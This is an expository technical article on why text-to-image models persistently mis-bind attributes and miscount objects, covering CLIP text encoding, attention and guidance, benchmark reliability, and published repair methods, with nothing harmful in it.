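# Why explicit instructions often fail to correct systematic errors in generative models

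## How a prompt steers an image generator, and how its errors are measured

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Qwen-Image and the image models inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The better ones rarely go wrong on a single object or a familiar scene, but they make more mistakes when a prompt sets several conditions together. Someone who types "a red cube and a blue sphere" may get two blue objects, and someone who asks for exactly five apples may get six. A prompt for a street with no cars quite often produces a street with cars. The natural response is to state the request more explicitly, but the same mistake frequently remains.

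Why an error persists despite an explicit instruction depends on how the image generator turns the prompt into a picture. Explaining it also requires a way to distinguish recurring errors from isolated ones.

### From words to picture

A network called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). Each vector depends on context, so in "a red cube and a blue sphere" the vector for "cube" also contains some information about "red". Together the vectors form the conditioning. The generator, the part of the system that draws the image, gets no other information about the prompt. For years the usual encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and which takes at most 77 tokens. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that FLUX.1-dev and the Stable Diffusion 3 models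 still use CLIP, so part of their conditioning omits the end of a long prompt.

The generator starts from a grid of random noise and turns it into an image over a few dozen steps. The seed, a number that the user can set or leave to chance, determines the starting grid. At each step, a diffusion model uses the conditioning to estimate the noise in the current grid, and the sampling procedure removes some of it. Roughly speaking, the early steps determine the layout and the later ones the detail. Flow models such as FLUX learn a slightly different quantity, the direction in which the grid should move from noise to image, but they generate images in much the same way.

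The words act on the grid through attention, an operation that mixes information from one set of vectors into another. The network treats the grid as a set of small regions. For each region *i* and each token *j* it computes a weight

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i comes from the region, k_j from the token, and d is the length of both vectors. The weights for one region add up to 1, and the region receives an average of the tokens' contributions in those proportions. A region where the cube is forming ought to put most of its weight on "cube" and "red" and very little on "blue". Nothing in the formula enforces this. The weights come out of training, and a region that gives weight to "cube" and to both colours receives a blend. In older models, whose generators have the U-Net design, the regions draw on the tokens while the tokens stay fixed. Most current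 ones use a transformer that puts tokens and regions into a single sequence, so the token vectors also change as the picture forms.

Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026), in *LogicVal*, describe this arrangement as soft conditioning: the prompt pulls the image towards certain outcomes, with no guarantee that every condition in it will hold. Left alone the pull tends to be weak, and nearly all systems strengthen it with a method that Ho and Salimans (2022) set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they deleted the conditioning from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

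ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the current noisy grid, c the conditioning, ∅ the empty prompt and s the guidance weight. (Ho and Salimans write the weight as 1 + w, which gives the same formula.) The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 it has its ordinary effect. Larger values move the image further toward the prompt than the network predicted, which makes images more typical of the prompt and less varied. A negative prompt, a separate input that lists unwanted content, replaces the empty prompt in this formula.

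Guidance multiplies the distinctions the conditioning already makes. If the predictions for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and for "a blue cube and a red sphere" hardly differ, a larger weight should strengthen the reds and blues but do little to determine which object gets which color. Some evidence suggests that changing the weight has a limited effect. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared weights of 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, settled on 7, and found almost the same results at the usual 4.5.

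Newer systems depart from this plan in several ways. Many use a full language model as the text encoder, which handles long and grammatically complex prompts better. Some generators are autoregressive, which means they produce the image as a sequence of small units, each conditioned on the prompt and the units before it, much as a language model produces text. In these generators, the seed fixes the random draws instead of a grid of noise. OpenAI's GPT Image is autoregressive, according to Abraham and colleagues, but Google has published too little about Gemini's image model for anyone to classify it. In hybrid systems, an autoregressive model plans the image and a diffusion model renders it. Many products also use a rewriter, a language model that expands the user's prompt before it reaches the generator.

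### Systematic errors, random errors and open requests

Suppose a prompt asks for a red cube beside a blue sphere, and the image shows a blue cube. One image is weak evidence of whether the error is random or systematic. Running the same prompt with another seed starts from different noise. If nine seeds in ten give a red cube, the blue one was a random error, and generating another image will probably fix it. A systematic error recurs in the same direction across seeds and reasonable wordings. In that case, the cube comes out blue for most seeds, even when the prompt is reworded as "a cube that is red, beside a sphere that is blue".

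*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) found two systematic errors in the image generators of the time. When IF-XL, a diffusion model from DeepFloyd, drew both objects named in a prompt, it tended to place the first one on the left, although the prompts asked equally often for left, right, above and below. Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to swap the colours of two objects.

A third possibility is that the prompt left the matter open. "A red cube and a blue sphere" specifies two shapes and two colours, but not the sizes, the background or which object stands on the left. If every seed puts the cube on the left, the pictures are monotonous but none of them is wrong. IF-XL's bias towards the left does no harm while the prompt leaves position open, but it becomes a systematic error once the prompt asks for the cube on the right. Even the specified parts leave some room for interpretation.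 When two people in Bhatnagar's study checked the same images for 55 prompts, they disagreed on five, each time over how to read a colour or a count.

### Who decides whether an image is right

Human ratings are the standard for checking other measures. But human raters are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. In the GenEval study, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88% of images. Most published numbers therefore come from software, of which there are two main kinds.

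The first kind relies on an object detector, a network that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. GenEval, one such test, has 553 prompts built from six templates, such as "a photo of a [colour] [object] and a [colour] [object]". Its program uses the detector's output to check that the objects are present, count them and compare the centres of their boxes for position. For colour, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues found that these verdicts agreed with human ones 83% of the time on 1,200 images, close to the rate at which people agreed with one another.

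The second kind is the vision-language judge, a model that takes an image and a question and returns an answer. The simplest method is to ask the judge whether the image shows the prompt and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Breaking the prompt into small questions works better. In *NegT2IBench*, a benchmark about negation, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) collected three human labels for each of 600 images and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 100 is perfect. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best judge they tried, reached 48.2 with one question per prompt and 74.3 with one question per object or statement. The judges were also sensitive to how a question was worded. Asking whether a bench is "non-wooden" instead of whether it is wooden lowered their agreement with the human labels by between 1.3 and 18.8 points.

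Detectors and vision-language judges can also err in opposite directions. Bhatnagar compared two ways of improving Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first was further training by reinforcement learning, with GenEval's detector supplying the reward. The second was to draw sixteen images from the original model and have a vision-language model pick one. Human raters scored the second method 5.5 percentage points below the first. A detector-based judge scored it 10.8 points below, because it rejected more of the original model's correct images than of the retrained model's. A vision-language judge scored it half a point above, because it accepted 35% of the wrong images that the other vision-language model had picked, but only 19% of the retrained model's wrong images. Results from a single automatic judge deserve some suspicion, particularly when the judge resembles something used in the method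 being tested.

### How GenEval drifted

GenEval became the standard test, and papers commonly reported gains on it of two or three points. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues re-examined it using 23,226 new human annotations of images from eight models. The table gives their results for six of these models, with prompts as originally worded. The last column shows the share of prompts in their new benchmark, GenEval 2, for which raters found every element correct.

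| Model | GenEval, automatic (%) | GenEval, human (%) | GenEval 2, human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 31.0 |

For the two oldest models, the program and the raters differ by about three points or less. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the gap is 17.7 points, and the automatic score ranks it below Qwen-Image, while the raters rank it slightly above. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and the newer images look different. The program's rules were also too rigid for some correct pictures. For example, a suitcase under a table fails because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. With rewritten prompts, raters passed 96.7% of Gemini's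 images, so GenEval had almost no room to measure further improvement.

Other studies have found the same thing by different methods, though their evidence is weaker. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for steering generation, used GPT-5.5 to audit 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them. That number is probably somewhat too high, because vision-language judges readily accept wrong images. *SANEval* (2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between GenEval's scores and human ratings of 500 images. But the rival metric it introduced reached only 0.22, and 0.10 when the human ratings were left unrounded, which suggests that the comparison was noisy.

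GenEval 2 has 800 prompts covering 40 kinds of object, half of them from outside the 80 that GenEval used. It adds materials and patterns, verbs such as "chasing", and counts up to seven. Kamath and colleagues grade each prompt by its number of "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, relations and counts, from three to ten; "a red cube and a blue sphere" has four. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best. Raters judged 85.3% of its atoms correct but only 35.8% of its images entirely correct. Much of this gap arises because an image is correct only if all its atoms are. If every atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being correct, the average over prompts of three to ten atoms would be about 38%. But atoms differ greatly in difficulty. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time and the right relative positions 60% of the time. Later models still have this problem. Abraham and colleagues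 tested four systems, including GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, on scenes of simple coloured shapes. The best one met a single condition 84% of the time and several conditions together 20% of the time.

The new benchmark also replaces the detector with a vision-language judge and a score named Soft-TIFA. The judge receives one question per atom, and Soft-TIFA combines the probabilities p₁ … p_N that the judge assigns to the correct answers, using either the ordinary average or the geometric mean, (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N). Suppose the picture shows a blue cube and a blue sphere, and the judge gives 0.98 to "cube", "blue" and "sphere" and 0.05 to "red". The ordinary average is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.47. One clear failure lowers the geometric mean more, which is appropriate if the whole prompt matters. The geometric mean separates correct from incorrect images well, but it is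 not a percentage of correct images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on it, while raters found 31.0% of its images fully correct.

This judge may not stay reliable. Kamath and colleagues tried three generations of Qwen's vision-language model as the judge and found that the single-question method agreed less with human judgement on image generators released after the judge. Asking one question per atom reduced this decline, but they expect this approach could still drift over time.

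### One image or the best of four

Benchmarks usually generate several images per prompt, and how they score those images greatly affects the result. GenEval generates four and averages over all of them. NegT2IBench reports that average as image accuracy and also reports prompt accuracy, the share of prompts for which at least one of the four images is correct. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write prompts, keeps only the best of four images.

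If each image succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The same model can thus score 30 or 76, depending on whether each image is scored separately or one success in four is enough. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how often a user who looks through four images will find a correct one, but a poor guide to a product that returns a single image.

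The 76% figure also holds only if every prompt has the same 30% chance of success. If the model instead always succeeded on three prompts in ten and never on the other seven, its average per image would still be 30%, but so would its best-of-four score. Real models fall between these two cases, and the closer they are to the first, the more of their errors another seed can fix. In Bhatnagar's test, a single image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was correct for 41.2% of 398 prompts. If every prompt had the same chance, sixteen draws would almost always have produced at least one correct image, but they did so for only 75.6% of prompts.

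Failures are more common for some kinds of prompts. When people checked the images themselves, they found a correct one among three images for 76% of the prompts that did not mention position. For prompts that did, such as those asking for one object to the left of another, they found a correct one among eight images only 52% of the time. For "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", 1,024 seeds yielded no image that passed both the automatic judges and a human check. This failure persisted across seeds, which is half of the definition of a systematic error. Every seed received the same prompt, so testing the other half, whether the failure persists when the prompt is reworded, requires a different experiment.

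## Attribute binding: which property belongs to which object

Attribute binding means giving each property to the object that the prompt attaches it to. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", red belongs to the cube and blue to the sphere. The prompt "a blue cube and a red sphere" has the same seven words in a different order, and the colors are swapped.

A text encoder that recorded only which words occur, and not their order, would produce what researchers call a bag of words. It would turn "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" into the same conditioning, so the generator's prediction would be the same for both at every step, and so would the difference that guidance multiplies. Which object came out red would depend on the seed and on what the training images had made likely. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. Five objects with five different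 colours allow 5! = 120 pairings, all with the same words, and only one is right.

CLIP resembles a bag of words closely enough to have shaped most of the research on attribute binding errors, though no commonly used encoder ignores word order completely.

### Errors that resemble wrong binding

Sometimes a generator leaves out an object, which Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) called catastrophic neglect in *Attend-and-Excite*. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a blue cat and a bowl, and Stable Diffusion drew the bowl but not the cat. In other images every object is present, but a colour spreads from its object to a neighbour or the background, as when the table beneath a red cube is also red.

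A model can also give an object its usual colour instead of the requested one, so that "a yellow strawberry" produces a red strawberry. The prompt contains no other object or colour that the red could have come from. *Magnet* (2024) calls this tendency attribute bias and finds it in CLIP's text encoder, where the vector for an object favours some colours over others. The bias is most serious for things with a natural colour, such as bananas.

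Generating an object on its own shows whether a colour error comes from the object's usual colour or from another object in the prompt. If "a yellow strawberry" comes out red for most seeds, the model is defaulting to the usual colour of strawberries. If the strawberry is yellow on its own and red only when the prompt also includes "a red cup", the model has applied the cup's colour to the strawberry.

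Published categories do not always separate these cases. *TIE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into concept loss and concept confusion. For "a brown boat and a blue cat", a picture of a brown boat alone is concept loss, and a picture of a blue boat and a brown cat is concept confusion. *TIE* also counts a cat without any blue as concept loss, whereas Chefer and colleagues classify a colour that attaches to nothing as incorrect binding. Failure rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

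### Why CLIP can ignore word order

OpenAI trained CLIP contrastively. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions, computes a similarity score for every image with every caption, and adjusts the two encoders so that the true pairs score higher than the mismatched ones. The mismatched captions nearly always describe a different scene. The encoders can match a photo of a red cube and a blue sphere to its caption, among captions about dogs and beaches, by registering only "cube", "sphere", "red" and "blue". The batch almost never includes a caption with the colours swapped, so training rarely penalises the encoders for ignoring which colour belongs to which object.

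Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They scrambled the words of the captions in two standard collections of photographs and had several models match images with captions again. Most models lost very little accuracy, so a model can do well at the task CLIP is trained on without using word order. They then tested whether models can tell which object has which property, using 28,748 cases that each pair a true description of a photograph with a false one in which the properties are swapped. In one case the photograph shows a cat that is crouching and a door that is open, and the false description calls the cat open and the door crouched. CLIP picked the true description 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other vision-language models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%, so not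 every such model has this weakness.

They also tried to fix this by adding captions with scrambled word order to the training batch as wrong answers, which helped only somewhat. In a later comparison in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), CLIP retrained this way reached 71% on the same kind of test, against 63% for the original.

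Koishigarina and colleagues mainly wanted to know where the pairs get lost. A matching test compares a text vector with an image vector, and it can fail because one of them lacks the pairs or because both contain them in forms that do not correspond. To find out which, the researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a frozen vector as input. For scenes of two coloured shapes, one probe per object had to predict that object's colour, out of eight, from CLIP's vector for the whole scene. The test pairs never occurred in the probes' training data, so the probes could not rely on memorised pairs. CLIP itself chose the right caption over the swapped one 58% of the time. The probes were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the text vector.

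Those figures are less striking beside a second baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders only to register which attributes were present, without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. A fair share of the text probe's success is therefore possible without training that requires binding. Their repair is better evidence that the text vector records which attribute belongs to which object. They left both encoders unchanged, multiplied the text vector by one learned matrix, and trained that matrix with colour-swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on the coloured shapes rose from 58% to 95%. A matrix cannot add information about a caption, so the text vector must already have contained the pairs. On photographs, the same repair raised accuracy only from 63% to 69%.

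The "bag of words" problem is less serious for image generators than the phrase suggests. A generator such as Stable Diffusion takes the text encoder's output as input, without having to match a text vector with an image vector, and that output does contain the pairs of properties and objects. Older generators seem to make poor use of it, though. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score from 0.38 to 0.54 by changing only CLIP's text vectors. The score comes from T2I-CompBench, where a vision-language model answers questions about each object, and its maximum is 1.

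### Why the later object fares worse

In CLIP's text encoder, the vector for each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", the vector for "cube" can absorb "red" but not "blue", while the vector for "sphere" can absorb "red" and "cube" as well as "blue". If this mixing causes binding errors, the later object should have more of them.

It does. Hong and colleagues took prompts of this form, kept 220 images in which both objects appeared, and sorted the colours by hand. The later object was much more likely to have a missing or wrong colour. They then looked for a sign of the problem in the vectors themselves and settled on a measure they call token entropy. For a token with vector c of length d it is

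H = −(1 / log d) · Σ_j p_j log p_j, where p_j = |c_j| / Σ_k |c_k|

H is 1 when all the entries are equal in size and falls towards 0 as a few entries dominate. The same noun had a higher H when it came later in the prompt, by an average of only 0.0033, but the difference was very consistent. Colours and objects that the generator got wrong or left out also had a higher H.

That correlation could have many causes, so Hong and colleagues tested it by changing the vectors directly. High-entropy vectors lie closer to a direction that all of CLIP's vectors share, and presumably carry less information specific to their own word. Turning the vectors towards the shared direction, without changing their length, raised the rate of lost concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%. Turning them away from it lowered the rate to 22.3%, and turning them in random directions made almost no difference.

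Another of their experiments located the step at which a colour becomes attached to its object. Blocking attention to the colour word raised the loss rate by 58.5 percentage points in the encoder's first layer, but by only 1.0 in a middle layer. The size of the disturbance does not explain this result, because blocking function words in the first layer changed the conditioning 8.4 times as much as blocking the colour word but raised the loss rate by only 1.5 points.

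The first layer's attention appears to depend largely on how close words are in the prompt. Hong and colleagues compared its attention between a colour and its own object with its attention between that colour and the other object. In one of the two CLIP encoders they examined, a randomly chosen correct pair had stronger attention than a wrong pair 98% of the time. The figure fell to 63%, where chance is 50%, when the wrong pairs were as far apart in the prompt as the correct ones. Once distance is accounted for, the attention therefore carries only a little information about which word modifies which.

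Spelling a request out may not help a generator that depends on CLIP, partly because CLIP's text encoder builds each word's vector only from that word and the words before it. To a reader, "a cube that is red" is as clear as "a red cube", and more emphatic. But in the longer phrase, the vector for "cube" cannot contain the colour because "red" comes later, and the extra words put the two further apart. Many newer systems supplement CLIP with T5, a language model whose encoder can also use later words.

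CLIP fills short prompts up to a fixed length with padding tokens, whose vectors come last and can contain information from every word. One experiment in *Magnet* put the colour either in the object's vector or in the vectors for the padding and the end marker. The colour in the padding and end-marker vectors had a significant effect on the image. These vectors belong to no particular object, so a colour could plausibly spread over a scene through them, though the experiment did not test that directly.

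### Repairing the attention maps

The rest of the explanation lies in the generator. A token's attention weights over the regions of the image form an attention map, which roughly shows where that word acts. In a correct image, the maps for "red" and "cube" cover the same regions and stay off the sphere. But nothing requires every object word to dominate some region, and Chefer and colleagues traced missing objects to the lack of such a requirement.

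Their method, Attend-and-Excite, leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the noisy grid while the image forms. At each step it computes the map for every object word, smooths it, and finds its highest value. It then calculates

L = max_s (1 − max_i A_s(i))

where A_s(i) is the weight of object word s in region i. L is large when some object word is weak everywhere. The method moves the grid a little in the direction that lowers L, z′ = z − α∇L, and the generator carries on from there. This happens only in the first 25 of 50 steps, because later steps no longer change where objects are. At three of those steps the method repeats the adjustment until every object word reaches a minimum weight, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8.

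With the same seed, the missing cat appeared. Colours also improved, although the loss L contains no term for colour. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which already mixes some "blue" into the vector for "cat", so strengthening "cat" also strengthens its colour.

SynGen, the method of *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023), addresses colours directly by aligning the attention maps of words that belong together. On one prompt set, human raters found proper binding in 59% of cases with plain Stable Diffusion and 95% with SynGen, while improper binding fell from 69% to 24%. The proper and improper figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because a colour can reach its own object and also spill onto the other. The gains were smaller on two other prompt sets, where proper binding rose from 48% to 75% on the harder one and from 53% to 64% on the other.

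Both methods kept the prompt the same, and the model produced pictures that it had usually failed to produce from the prompt alone. At least for these prompts, the model could draw the right properties on the right objects.

The repairs have not carried over well to later models. Hong and colleagues adapted both methods to Stable Diffusion XL and scored them on T2I-CompBench. Plain Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.594 for colour, Attend-and-Excite 0.593 and SynGen 0.595, while the time per image rose from about 10 seconds to 63 and 22. A weak adaptation might explain part of this, since neither method was designed for that model and Hong and colleagues were presenting a rival. Their own method, TIE, changes the text vectors once, before generation starts. Among other things it moves the vector for "red" towards "cube" and away from "sphere". For the first of these moves the update is

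c′_red = (1 − α) · c_red + α · c_cube

with a larger α when the first layer's attention between the two words is weak. TIE raised the colour score to 0.700. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.784 with no repair at all, and TIE added only 0.01 to that.

### What current models get right

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) give the clearest human ratings for separate properties. For each of 27 kinds of failure, they wrote 25 to 30 prompts meant to provoke it, and a person judged each image. The table shows the share of correct images for three kinds of binding.

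| Model | Colour (%) | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 97 | 30 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 93 | 30 | 53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 97 | 50 | 63 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 93 | 60 | 43 |

Each cell has about 30 images, so one image changes a score by roughly 3 points, and the four newer models are effectively tied on colour. The gap between them and Stable Diffusion XL is far too large to be chance. Prompts with one or two objects in ordinary colours, the standard example of a binding failure in 2022 and 2023, are now mostly solved.

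The most common explanation for the improvement is the text encoder. Stable Diffusion XL relies on CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5. *oboro* (2025), which describes a generator trained on limited data, calls that combination a significant breakthrough, with CLIP supplying the things to draw and T5 the syntax. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues guessed that T5 was the reason Google's Imagen handled combinations better than its rivals. The guess is reasonable, but Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also replaced the U-Net with a transformer that updates text and image together, and developers have increasingly trained on detailed captions written by other models. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

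Models do much worse on shape and texture than on colour, and the prompts may be part of the reason. One of Hayes and colleagues' shape prompts describes a pyramid-shaped cloud above a circular lake, and one of their texture prompts describes a marble boat on a sea of sandpaper. Such a prompt can fail because the cloud keeps its usual shape, even if the objects don't swap properties. But the colour prompts were strange too (one was "a miniature red sheep driving a white car"), and the newer models nearly always followed them. These models apply an unusual colour much more reliably than an unusual shape. This seems natural, since a red sheep is still easy to recognise as a sheep, while a pyramid-shaped cloud has lost most of what makes it look like a cloud.

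Closed models show the same order. In *SANEval*'s human ratings, six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4.0 Ultra, scored 0.80 to 0.97 out of 1 for colour, 0.65 to 0.92 for texture and 0.43 to 0.85 for shape. GPT Image 1 scored highest for shape and Seedream 3.0 lowest, but the rankings of individual models are uncertain because raters saw only 100 images for each property, split among the six models.

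### Many objects and unusual sizes

Adding objects makes binding harder. SANEval's automatic scorer finds each object in the image, cuts it out, asks a vision-language judge what colour, shape or texture it has, and gives partial credit for near matches. Averaged over the same six models, the scores fall as prompts name more objects:

| Objects in prompt | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
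| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 3–5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 6–10 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| More than 10 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The scores themselves are clearly too low. A prompt with one object leaves nothing to mix up, and these models do not get the colour of a single object wrong a third of the time. The scorer gives zero to any object its detector misses, and it agrees only weakly with human raters. The downward trend is more believable, but crowded pictures are also harder for a detector, and the audit of SANEval checked only the boxes the detector returned, not how many objects it missed. Some of the decline may therefore come from the scorer.

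The same scorer rates every model, so the differences between models are informative. Seedream 3.0's colour score drops from 0.63 with one object to 0.52 with more than ten, while Imagen 3.0's drops from 0.59 to 0.25. The two models score nearly the same on easy prompts, so a test limited to one or two objects would miss most of the difference.

Size is the other persistent difficulty. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models released between 2022 and 2026, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to GPT-Image-1.5, on 1,000 prompts each. It sorted the models into three groups by overall score and the prompts into 42 categories. Size binding, as in "a tiny toy robot standing next to a large cardboard box", was among the lowest-scoring categories in all three groups. It was also a weakness of the best model in each group, including GPT-Image-1.5, which had the highest overall score,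 0.934 out of 1. The scores come from a vision-language judge and give image quality the same weight as agreement with the prompt, so a low score for size may partly reflect badly drawn objects.

The hardest size prompts contradict the real world, for example by making a normally small thing larger than a normally big one. Marjit and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned visual priors, meaning the proportions typical of their training images. Similarly, a strawberry's usual red can displace the yellow a prompt requests. Size is harder to correct than colour, though, because a robot looks tiny only in comparison with something else, so the generator has to scale two objects against each other.

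## Counting: drawing an exact number of things

Exact counting in generation means that the image contains the number of objects of a given kind that the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for five apples, a picture with six fails, however good the apples look. Unlike a robot's apparent size, which depends on one other object in the picture, the count depends on every apple.

A request for "many apples" is easier to satisfy than one for an exact number, since a picture of twelve or of thirty would fit. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called GeckoNum that tests both kinds of request. Twelve models were given 1,386 prompts, and people who never saw the prompts counted or described the objects in the images. DALL·E 3, the best model at the time, drew the exact number 45.2% of the time when asked for up to ten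 objects. When the prompt asked for "many", raters picked the matching description for 98% of its images. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because raters had only three descriptions to choose from. Eleven of the twelve models did better on "many" than on "a few" or "no".

Counting the objects in a finished picture is a separate skill from drawing the right number, and models also make mistakes at it. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 96% of synthetic dot patterns but for only 51% of photographs with 8 to 80 objects. An image generator can also serve as a rough counter. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added noise to pictures of 1 to 50 rabbits and checked which number in the prompt helped FLUX.1-dev predict that noise best. The best-performing numbers clustered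 around 14 for smaller groups and around 30 for larger ones, so the model could distinguish few rabbits from many but could do little more.

### Separate objects and a shared total

*Make It Count* (Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why drawing an exact number of objects is hard. The generator has to keep each object distinct from others that look like it and may overlap with it, and it has to get the total right across the whole image. Attention handles a colour more easily than a total. A region where an apple is forming can apply "red" directly from the prompt, but it can't apply "five" that way, because whether another apple belongs there depends on what all the other regions are drawing.

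Binyamin and colleagues first checked whether Stable Diffusion XL represents objects individually. They examined its self-attention features, the vectors that regions of the picture use to exchange information. In most layers, the features of several kittens on a branch blended together, but in one layer, about halfway through the noise schedule, each kitten had distinct features.

CountGen uses this layer to count objects while the image is still forming. It finds the regions that attend to "kittens", groups them with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and counts each group as one kitten. If there are too many, it deletes the smallest. If there are too few, a small extra network adds outlines one at a time in places that fit the layout, so that a row of four kittens becomes a row of six. Stable Diffusion XL then draws the image while a loss pulls "kittens" into the outlines and a mask keeps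 them out of the background. On one set of prompts, human raters found the right number in 48% of images, up from 29% for the plain model. On another set, accuracy rose from 26% to 54%.

The model therefore represented the kittens as separate objects, but the clustering algorithm and the extra network counted them and compared the count with the number in the prompt.

Objects can also merge. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, model this by dropping n objects at random into M places, each of which can show only one separate object. Two objects in the same place merge into one. The chance that all n stay separate is

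P = (1 − 1/M) · (1 − 2/M) · … · (1 − (n − 1)/M)

and the expected number lost is about n(n − 1)/(2M) when n is small compared with M. With M = 100, ten objects all stay separate 63% of the time. Thirty do so less than 1% of the time, and about four of them disappear on average. If each object goes to an empty place with probability λ and to a random place otherwise, the expected loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ, so a regular arrangement should help. In Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, prompts that asked for a grid did score higher (0.45 on a scale to 1) than prompts that asked for a scene or a random arrangement (0.31 and 0.32). Grid pictures may also have larger objects and plainer backgrounds, though, which would make them easier to draw and to score.

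Merging can only make a count too low, but Kajić and colleagues found that all twelve models they tested tended to draw too many objects, so merging is at most part of the explanation.

### What the starting noise settles

To train the network that adds outlines, Binyamin and colleagues needed pairs of pictures that differed by one object. They made these pairs by keeping the same starting noise and changing "two cats" to "three cats" in the prompt. This usually preserved the layout, because the early steps determine it while the picture is still mostly noise.

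Some random seeds produce the right number of objects much more often than others. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and generated 480 images from each of five seeds. A vision-language judge found the right number in 41.0% of images from the best seed and in 28.3% to 31.9% from the others. For kinds of object not in the first test, the best seed reached 38.3% and the worst 17.5%. Each seed tends to place objects in the same areas, whatever the objects are. Some often produce a two-by-two arrangement, which leaves room for four objects, while others crowd everything into a small part of the picture.

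Li and colleagues then tried 100 seeds and kept the three best for each number:

| Objects requested | Random seeds, correct (%) | Best three seeds, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 18.3 |

Choosing the seed helped a lot for three and four objects but made almost no difference for five and six. It also limits a user to a few layouts. Li and colleagues avoided this limit by training the model further on its own images from good seeds, which raised its average from 37.5% to 48.5% without any choice of seed. The same training on images from random seeds raised it to 41.8%.

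Zhao and colleagues traced much of the problem to the starting noise. After fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev on synthetic pictures with known numbers of objects, they paired each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts. A given noise put objects in nearly the same positions for different prompts and tended to produce a particular count. When prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, the counts in about half of the images clustered around particular numbers, regardless of the number requested.

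They then encoded the number in the noise by marking out one box per object and scaling down the noise inside the boxes. Training the model with this noise raised its exact accuracy on requests for 1 to 50 objects from 20.0% to 85.3%. A prompt that listed every object one by one reached only 25.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also concluded that larger models and more data would not solve counting. Exact accuracy stayed below 23% across models of 2.5 to 12 billion parameters and training sets of 1,000 to 500,000 pictures, and they suggested that the diffusion architecture causes the limit. The experiment does not establish this, because they added a small set of trainable weights to pretrained models and trained only those weights for 10,000 steps, rather than training larger models from scratch.

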